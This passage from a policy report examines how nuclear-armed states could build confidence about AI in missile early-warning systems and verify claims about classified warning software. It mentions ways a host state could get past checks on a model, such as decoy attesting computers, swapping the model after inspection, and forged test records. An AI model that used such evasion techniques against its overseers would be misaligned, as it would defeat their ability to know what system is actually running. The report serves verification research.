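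Some promises about AI would be easy to break quickly. A state might say that its warning tool runs in advisory mode, or that it has switched off an automatic function. If operators can reverse the setting from a keyboard, a rival has to assume that they might do so in a crisis. A promise not to install the connection that the automatic function needs is more reassuring, because breaking it takes engineers, equipment and time.

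### The two warning centres

In late 1999, governments worried that computers that stored years as two digits would misread 2000 as 1900. American officials feared that Russian warning screens might go blank or show false attacks. The two defence ministries set up a temporary Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. From late December to mid-January, about 20 Russian officers worked shifts with American colleagues, watching processed data from American sensors, with a direct line to Moscow. Russia had cut off military contacts that spring over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but resumed cooperation before the center opened.

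Several conditions helped. The danger was tied to a known date, so neither side could put off the decision. It came from a programming shortcut that both countries had used, so attending did not mean admitting a weakness. The United States supplied the data and the building, and the Russians gave up little beyond their officers' time. The arrangement also had an end date, which limited what either side could learn.

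The centre's success was modest because no serious false alarm tested it. American officials said the sensors detected short-range missiles that Russian forces had fired in the war in Chechnya, an event the officers could discuss on the spot. The centre gave Russia a second source of information in case Russian computers malfunctioned, but it did not provide evidence that those computers were reliable.

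Clinton and Vladimir Putin then tried to make the idea permanent. In June 2000 they signed an agreement for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where officers from both countries would work together all year and both governments would supply data on missile and space launches. They expected it to open within about a year. But negotiators could not agree on whether Russia could tax the American equipment or who would be liable for accidents during construction. Relations then worsened over missile defence. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev endorsed the plan in 2009, but the centre still did not open.

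Taxes and liability may have been the real obstacle in the first year, but they do not explain the decades since, because governments that badly wanted the centre could have resolved those issues. Unlike its predecessor, the Moscow centre had no deadline, required data from both sides and needed a permanent building on one side's territory, all of which gave unwilling officials reasons to wait.

A state about to add AI to its warning system could copy the Colorado arrangement more easily than the Moscow one. It could invite a rival's officers for the first 60 days of operation, seat them in a separate room and show them processed alerts from both the new tool and the old software. The officers could explain a false alarm to their own capital as it happened, and they would be there during the weeks when the crew had the least experience. They would not learn the tool's error rate, because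 60 days is too short to measure a failure expected once in ten years. The two governments should settle liability, visas and equipment before announcing anything.

### Where talks stood at the end of 2026

The five nuclear-weapon states have held informal talks about doctrine, known as the P5 process, since 2010. Their officials met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), but none has publicly described the discussions. France, which chairs the process, had said in April that it wanted to cover strategic risks, nuclear testing, the production of material for weapons and a future security framework. It did not list AI, though "strategic risks" could include it.

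The European Leadership Network wants the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to discuss how people keep control when AI is used, how states tell one another about AI incidents, and how warning centres should handle AI-produced assessments. The five are a sensible group for discussing definitions and doctrine because the right officials already meet. But they meet rarely and never at leader level, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not take part.

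Washington and Beijing have moved faster on AI. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side. The American text calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese text calls them the AI Dialogue. The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean the same technology, but it is an early reason to exchange definitions.

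Neither text defines an incident. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the line. Those questions matter as much for nuclear command. A wrong label inside a Chinese warning centre might be an AI incident, a nuclear incident or a military secret, and officers need to know which before an alarm sounds. As the Norwegian rocket case showed, whoever receives the message must also be able to reach the warning crews.

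In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he also described a direct line for promptly warning each other of serious incidents. An exchange on testing before release would come closer to addressing reliability than the 2024 China–US affirmation on human control did. But "release" suggests commercial models, and he did not say the exchange would cover military software.

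Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement the next day that the two had agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved. If his account is accurate, the agreement covers more than nuclear weapons, but "major" and "involved" are both open to interpretation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An American official's summary of a conversation is weak evidence of Chinese policy. Neither government appears to have published an account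 of a working session of the dialogue or said that the incident channel is in operation.

Putin joined the two presidents in Shenzhen the same day. The three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, the first such joint undertaking by the three largest nuclear powers. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement sets out no steps, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it gives no time frame. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three.

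The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests building on this with a three-way agreement on launch notices and a Chinese risk reduction centre. The American and Russian centres work around the clock, and on 11 September 2001 the United States used them to assure Russia that American forces on alert were not a threat to it. Staff at a Chinese centre could receive reports of AI incidents without the need for a new AI institution.

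### Why governments hold back

The simplest reason states withhold information is fear of exposing a weakness. A deployment notice reveals when inexperienced crews will start using new software, and an incident report may point to a blind spot. This matters more to a state with a smaller arsenal. Kang puts China's stockpile at more than 600 warheads and those of the United States and Russia at more than 5,000 each. Beijing has long relied on uncertainty about its forces to help them survive an attack. It may therefore agree to discuss test principles but not which sensors feed the tool. Asking every state for the same detail would seem fair but would put China at greater risk.

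Governments are also reluctant to restrict their future choices while they are still learning what a technology can do. An American official who promises today to notify Beijing of every AI tool in early warning can't know how many there will be in five years. Perry World House considers this obstacle real but overstated, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly. That argument is persuasive for warning systems, which take years to procure, but less so for the language models that analysts already use. A promise limited to named functions would leave governments more freedom than one covering AI in general.

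Disputes over other issues also disrupt talks about AI. China did not follow up its November 2023 nuclear arms control meeting with the United States, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States ended its stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. In October 2026, an American official publicly accused China of a secret nuclear test in the same week as the private consultations in New York. Standing arrangements survive such disputes better than a series of meetings. Officials who must send a notice on a fixed occasion, for example, can do so without a minister agreeing to another meeting. The European Council on Foreign Relations observes that the United States and Russia still carry out several risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, even though their last treaty limiting strategic forces expired in February 2026.

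Officials may also be unable to judge what they hear. Wehsener and colleagues found that policymakers knew too little about AI to identify ways of evaluating systems that use it. Diplomats could return from an exchange on testing without knowing whether the methods were any good, so each side should send at least one person who has tested such software.

Disarmament advocates object that discussing how to integrate AI safely makes integration look acceptable. Once two nuclear powers have agreed on test principles, a third can cite them as permission. Puscas records a similar argument over autonomous weapons. A number of states insisted that confidence-building must not replace a binding treaty, while others treated it as a goal in itself. The Rome Declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, wording that could allow integration that is not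 reckless. The European Leadership Network answers that treaty talks will take years and that voluntary exchanges can establish the practices a treaty would later need.

Some nuclear-armed states have the opposite worry, that a special notice for AI marks the technology as suspect. India warned at the UN against stigmatising it. The standard diplomatic solution to such disputes is a sentence stating that the exchange does not prejudice anyone's position. The notice about the warning tool could end with a statement that sending or receiving it implies no position on whether AI belongs in nuclear command.

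## Verifying claims about classified software

A rival that receives a notice about the warning tool has only the sender's word that the tool passed its tests and that it has no path to a launch order. Verification means gathering evidence that lets the rival check such claims independently. The United States and the Soviet Union learned to verify claims about missiles, which are large, slow to build and hard to hide.

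### Why counting missiles was easier

Under the first arms limitation agreements, in 1972, each side counted the other's launchers from satellites. Later treaties also required each side to declare where its weapons were and let inspectors visit to check. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest of these systems, although the inspectors mostly made simple measurements.

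Inspectors used one such measurement to verify compliance with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that trained experts can independently check a physical measurement against an objective standard, and that nothing comparable exists for AI.

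Satellite images cannot show whether a warning centre uses AI. Unlike a missile, which can be in only one silo at a time, an AI model can be copied many times, and engineers can replace the copy in service within minutes without a factory or flight test.

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests three ways to verify limits on military AI: intrusive inspections, limits on computing hardware, and rules on features that outsiders can see, such as a vehicle's size or payload. A program on a server has no visible features. Hardware limits suit very large models, which take thousands of specialised chips to train, but a classifier that sorts infrared detections may be small enough to train on a few machines. That leaves some form of inspection, but Rakotoarimanga (2026) warns in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that AI in command systems is hard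 to monitor with the inspections and flight-test data that earlier treaties used.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Rivals often fail to agree on inspections even when both would gain from a deal. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must reveal enough for the monitoring state to catch cheating, but not so much that this state gains a large military advantage. If no level of access meets both conditions, no deal is possible.

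Their model puts the first requirement in a formula. A state that secretly arms succeeds in each period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, its rival detects the attempt with probability τ. Either event ends the deal. With future payoffs counted at full value, a deal without inspections can work only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is what the deal saves the two sides, and a cheat risks losing it. G is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is punished, and k is the cost of trying. If λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 50 and k is 1, the rival needs at least an 11 per cent chance of detecting the attempt. If G doubles to 100, the rival needs at least a 39 per cent chance. When satellites and spies cannot provide that chance of detection, the state has to open itself to inspection, and the second requirement starts to matter.

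Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off throughout the history of arms control. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses. But the great powers agreed to limit capital ships, because spies could count them and no inspectors were needed. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and other governments were never convinced that its weapons programmes had ended.

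For warning software, the first requirement is fairly mild because a government that skips its tests gains no new weapon. The second is much stricter because inspectors might learn where the sensors see poorly, which rooms an enemy should destroy first and how many officers work at night. If they obtained the model's weights, their government could search in private for inputs that make the model miss a launch or report a false one. A model is also easier to steal than a missile, since it fits on a drive and its owner may never notice the copy.

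A partial solution is what *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls demonstrable control over information. The two sides have to limit what the inspectors collect, and the host has to be able to confirm that they collected nothing more. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the idea to AI and describes the engineering task as separating evidence of compliance from secret information. It adds that a host has to consider what a rival may infer years later by using better software to re-examine the data it kept.

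### How warhead inspectors can avoid learning the design

Weapons scientists have long worked on a physical version of this problem. Inspectors can confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement also reveals something about the design. An information barrier is a computer between the detector and the inspector that compares the full measurement with agreed criteria and shows only a green or a red light.

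Both sides then have to trust the computer. The inspector fears that the host has rigged it to always show green, and the host fears that the inspector has hidden a memory chip inside. One remedy is for the host to supply several identical devices and let the inspector choose which to use and which to take apart.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. It compares the inspected item with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Neutrons pass through each object into a row of detectors, which the host has secretly loaded with starting counts. The host chooses these counts so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to a total of about 1,000. If 600 neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead to one detector, for example, the host preloads that detector with 400. When the item is genuine, the inspector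 sees about 1,000 everywhere and learns nothing about the shape inside. A fake that let 750 neutrons through to the detector in the example would give a total of 1,150 there.

A dishonest host could preload 250 to suit the fake. To guard against this, the host prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector decides which goes behind the template and which behind the item. A host that tailored one set to the fake would have an even chance of escaping detection in one round, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance over ten rounds.

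Glaser and his colleagues tested the idea in simulations. A 2016 laboratory experiment tested it with metal cubes in place of warheads, but no treaty has used the method. It shows only that two objects match, so inspectors need some other reason to believe that the template is real. Once they have confirmed a warhead, they can seal it in a container and check the seal a year later. They can also seal a computer, but its software may have to change before they return.

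### Inspecting the gap between networks

The rewritten pledge's promise to keep the tool disconnected from the launch systems is the one most like a missile limit. Inspectors can check this gap, or firebreak, without seeing the model.

The host would declare a plan of the rooms on each side and list everything that crosses between them. Inspectors would arrive at short notice, after staff had covered the screens and labels. They would follow each cable to its end, search for radio links and put tamper-evident seals on unused ports.

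The two sides could limit what inspectors see by letting them open only some of the equipment, chosen at random. If one of ten cabinets hides a forbidden link and the inspectors open three, they have a 30 per cent chance of finding it. Over four visits, with a new random choice each time, the chance rises to 76 per cent, provided the host leaves the link in place.

A clean inspection shows that inspectors found no forbidden link in the declared rooms that day, but there might be one in another building. Baker describes how the international system for checking civil nuclear sites first focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections.

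Software can also reach an isolated network on removable drives, as the Stuxnet worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges probably did. Inspectors should therefore ask how staff carry files between the isolated network and other systems.

Seals, declared plans and short-notice visits are proven techniques, but there appears to be no public record of a nuclear-armed state letting a rival trace the cables in a working command centre. A state could start by letting a rival inspect a training centre, which would expose less but provide weaker evidence.

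### A demonstration on agreed cases

In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured the yield of an American nuclear test in Nevada, and a month later Americans did the same at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. These Joint Verification Experiments let each side try its instruments on the other's territory, and helped the two governments agree on how to verify a treaty limiting the size of tests. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) includes a photograph of the two countries' flags flying above the Nevada tower.

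To test a warning tool, the two sides could first assemble 10,000 recordings of harmless events, such as sunlit clouds, in the format the host's sensors use. On the day of the test, the visitors would pick 300 at random. The host would run the tool on them in a closed room and show the visitors only how many it labeled as launches.

If the tool mislabelled no events in the demonstration, the visitors could be 95 per cent confident that it mislabels fewer than one in 100 such events. The pledge allows only one in 3.65 million, so a demonstration can expose a very bad tool but cannot confirm that a tool meets the pledge.

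The host could also cheat by running a different program, training the tool on the whole pool, or having a technician type the answers. The visitors might try to learn how to disguise a real launch by submitting recordings that look slightly more like a launch each time, to find where the label changes. Fixing the pool in advance and showing only a total makes this much harder. The procedure needs no new technology, though agreeing on the recordings could take a long time.

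### Committing to a file with a hash

Visitors to a demonstration cannot tell which program they are watching. A cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size, helps identify it. The widely used SHA-256 calculation produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one digit in a model's weights gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a secret model from its string or to construct a second file with the same string.

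A state can use a cryptographic hash to commit itself to a file without showing it. It adds a long random number to the file, computes the hash and gives the 64 characters to its rival. Later it can reveal the file and the number, and the rival can repeat the calculation. The random number matters when the file has few possible contents. Without it, if the file contained only "pass" or "fail", the rival could hash both words and see which one matched.

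Revealing the model would give away the secret, but the state can reveal test records one at a time. It hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one string remains. With 1,024 records, the rival can check any one of them against the final string using ten other hashes, while the remaining records stay hidden. In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar scheme for nuclear weapons declarations, which would let a state commit to a full list and reveal it in stages.

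A matching hash proves that the file has not changed since the state committed to it, but not that its contents are true, because a state can hash a forged test record as easily as a genuine one. A state could also commit to 20 versions of a tool and later mention only the one that passed. Both sides should therefore keep a numbered list of every commitment and ask what happened to each. Hashing is a mature technology, and software companies routinely publish hashes so that customers can check their downloads.

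### Hardware that reports what it ran

A hash identifies a program but does not show that a particular computer ran it. Some processors can provide evidence of this through remote attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, and when a program starts, the chip computes its hash. An inspector sends a new random number so that the host cannot replay an old answer. The chip returns the number and the hash with a digital signature that only its key can produce. The inspector checks the signature with the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the hash with the one the state committed to.

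In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype called Attestable Audits, which runs standard tests on the language model Llama 3.1 inside protected hardware. The model's owner and the auditor can get a result they both accept without showing each other their confidential data. Testing warning software requires a similar arrangement.

But the host of a warning centre owns the machine and has a state's resources to attack it. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report. China is also unlikely to run its warning centre on a chip with a key installed by an American company, and the United States would have little reason to trust a signature from a Chinese chip.

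A network link for the inspector's questions would also give an enemy a way into the warning system. Instead, an officer could carry the inspector's random number in on paper and bring the signed answer out the same way.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker published with four colleagues in 2025, recommends combining six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. Some of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. The proposals concern AI that uses thousands of advanced chips, so they would have to be adapted considerably for a single classified server.

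### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. A friend says they are different colours. She puts them behind her back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. He then says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. If he succeeds, she can be confident that the colours differ, although she still does not know which ball is red.

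A state can prove how its AI model labels a recording without revealing the model's weights. A neural network's output comes from a long series of simple calculations, which can be written as equations. The state commits to the weights, runs the model on the recording and uses these equations to produce a mathematical proof that the weights give the label "harmless". If it had changed the weights or the label, the proof would almost certainly fail. The rival can check the proof on its own computer, and neither side has to trust a chip.

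In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues showed how to combine such proofs into evidence that a model with secret weights achieved a stated score on a public test. The same year, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported proving one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 3 million trials would take one machine about 86 years. If a small classifier needed one second per proof, the same number of trials would take about 35 days.

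These proofs cover only the calculation, so a valid proof gives a misleading impression of the tool if the recordings are fake or unlike real conditions. The state should prove only the total, because a rival that sees many individual labels can train an imitation of the model. Daley notes that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what the exchange reveals under stated assumptions, but cannot settle how much remaining risk a government should accept or who should judge ambiguous evidence. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, which is far from a complete system that could withstand a hostile state. The method works for small models in the laboratory, but its use on classified military software appears to be untested.

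### A neutral evaluator

None of these technical methods can show whether the tests were sensible, but someone reading the assurance case might notice that all the recordings came from one summer and ask how the system performs in winter.

Two rival states could appoint a small team from countries they both trust. The team would work in a closed room on the host's territory, run its own tests and leave its notes behind. It would give both governments a short statement in a form agreed beforehand, such as "the tool met the published standard in our tests". Without an agreed form, the host might edit the statement afterwards to remove criticism.

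The result is only as reliable as the team is skilled and honest. Each government will suspect that the other has recruited a team member, and experts can remember secrets without taking notes. *Through a Glass, Darkly* predicts that military AI will remain highly classified, which will make any external evaluation difficult. Neutral countries may also have few people who understand both machine learning and missile warning.

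Panda distinguishes the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an obvious model for verification, from arms control. The agency mainly checks whether states divert civil nuclear material to weapons, whereas arms control treaties let states check promises they have made to each other. Between 1996 and 2002, the agency did work with the United States and Russia on a system to monitor material from their weapons programmes behind information barriers, but the two governments never put it into practice.

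Panda and the nuclear policy specialist James McKeon recommend preparing the technical work even when agreement seems unlikely. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent for this. Daley recounts that it spent two decades developing and testing ideas that were later used in the verification system for the nuclear test ban. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

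### The sorting tool, from commitment to result

The government in the rewritten pledge could combine several methods to support its limit of one false launch label in ten years:

1. The safety authority freezes the tool and gives the rival a hash of its code and weights. It also publishes the false-alarm limit and the test plan.
2. The tool runs for six months with its output hidden from duty officers. Every hour the centre sends the rival a hash of the new recordings, so that it cannot quietly replace them later.
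3. The government gives the rival a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model, run on all the committed recordings, produced no false launch labels.
4. Inspectors check that the tool has no connection to the launch systems.
5. When the tool enters service, the computer that runs it attests to the hash of its software.

A six-month trial with no false labels would rule out only rates above about six a year, and the promised limit is 60 times stricter. The rival would have useful evidence that the tool was not very poor, but it would depend on the government's own testing for evidence that the tool met the promised limit.

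The government might try to close this gap with 11 million old recordings, but its developers could have trained the model on them. If the tool mislabeled 30 of them, the government could also replace those 30 before committing to the set. Inspectors who opened 300 recordings at random would have only about one chance in 1,200 of seeing a replacement. New recordings are safer because the model is already frozen when they are made, though the government could still filter them in the hour before it sends the hash.

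The rival also has to believe that the recordings came from working satellites. The government can disclose a few recordings to show this, but each one reveals something about what its sensors can see.

### The model that goes into service

Even if all the evidence is genuine, it proves claims only about the model that the government tested. The information officers see on their screens and act on may come from a different program. A host could test one model and install another after the inspectors leave.

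Attestation by the computer in the warning centre helps, but the host could leave that computer running as a decoy and send the satellite feed to a second machine. So inspectors would have to trace the feed into the attesting computer and trace its output to the officers' screens. They could then seal the cabinet and return at short notice. This makes substitution harder but shows the rival one of the most sensitive data paths in the building.

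Timing remains a weakness because engineers may be able to change a model in ten minutes, while inspectors need hours or days to arrive. Requiring a warning centre to give an attested answer within minutes would shorten that gap, but its staff might refuse during a crisis because they were busy or feared an attack. The rival could then mistake the refusal for evidence of cheating.

Even an honest change to the software, such as repairing a security flaw, means the hash no longer matches. Without a rule for emergency repairs, the host has to choose between leaving the flaw in place and appearing to cheat. The two governments need such a rule, which could require, for example, notice within a day and a new certificate within a month, with the older software in use until then.

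A long deception would also need many people to keep quiet, including technicians, crews and perhaps the safety authority. This is a reason to protect whistleblowers, but a rival should not count on one coming forward in a closed political system.

The state itself benefits from the same checks. If a technician loads the wrong version by mistake, a safety authority that compares the installed hash with the certified one every day will detect the error without any foreign inspector. This internal check takes little effort, and the state can introduce it before any negotiation.

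### Which claims a rival can check

The table compares the six methods. Readiness here means readiness for use between hostile states, which is much more demanding than commercial use.

| Method | What it can support | Main gap | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting separation | No link in the rooms inspected | Other rooms, later changes | Proven techniques, new setting |
| Joint demonstration | Few errors on the agreed cases | Rare errors, a different program | Feasible now |
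| Hash commitment | A file has not changed | Whether its contents are true | Mature |
| Hardware attestation | A certain program ran on a certain chip | Stolen keys, decoy computers | Prototypes, with known attacks |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model gave a stated result | False or unsuitable recordings | Laboratory use on small models |
| Neutral evaluator | An expert judgement on the evidence | Trust, leaks and later changes | No institution exists |

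Architecture claims are easier to verify than performance claims. Inspectors can look for a forbidden cable with simple tools, though they can never prove that no link exists. To check a performance claim, a rival needs to know which model is in service, whether the test data were suitable and whether conditions have changed. Even then, the rival cannot learn more about very rare errors than the owner knows.

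In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) prefer numerical safety goals to rules about design. They argue that there is no simple way to verify pledges of human control, and that fixed rules are very hard to verify for something as intangible as AI. They draw on civil nuclear regulation, where American regulators set a goal of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. They suggest that states could, for example, keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in 10 million per year.

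Engineers would estimate this risk with an event tree. They might start with false threat data, then estimate the chance that backup systems fail to correct it and the chance that operators fail to notice. They would multiply these figures along each path, add the results, and compare the total with the limit.

This is a good way for a state to examine its own system, because it includes people and backups as well as the AI. But it does not make the claim easier for a rival to check, because the rival cannot observe most of the probabilities, and a small change in several of them could move the total across the limit. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. Their criticism of design rules applies best to vague ones such as "a human in the loop", since inspectors can check specific ones such as "no cable between these two networks".

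Governments will still have to decide how much evidence is enough. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The negotiators did not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Two governments that cannot agree on access to a warning model could make a similar bargain, in which inspectors check the separation between their networks and each side remains responsible for testing its own software.
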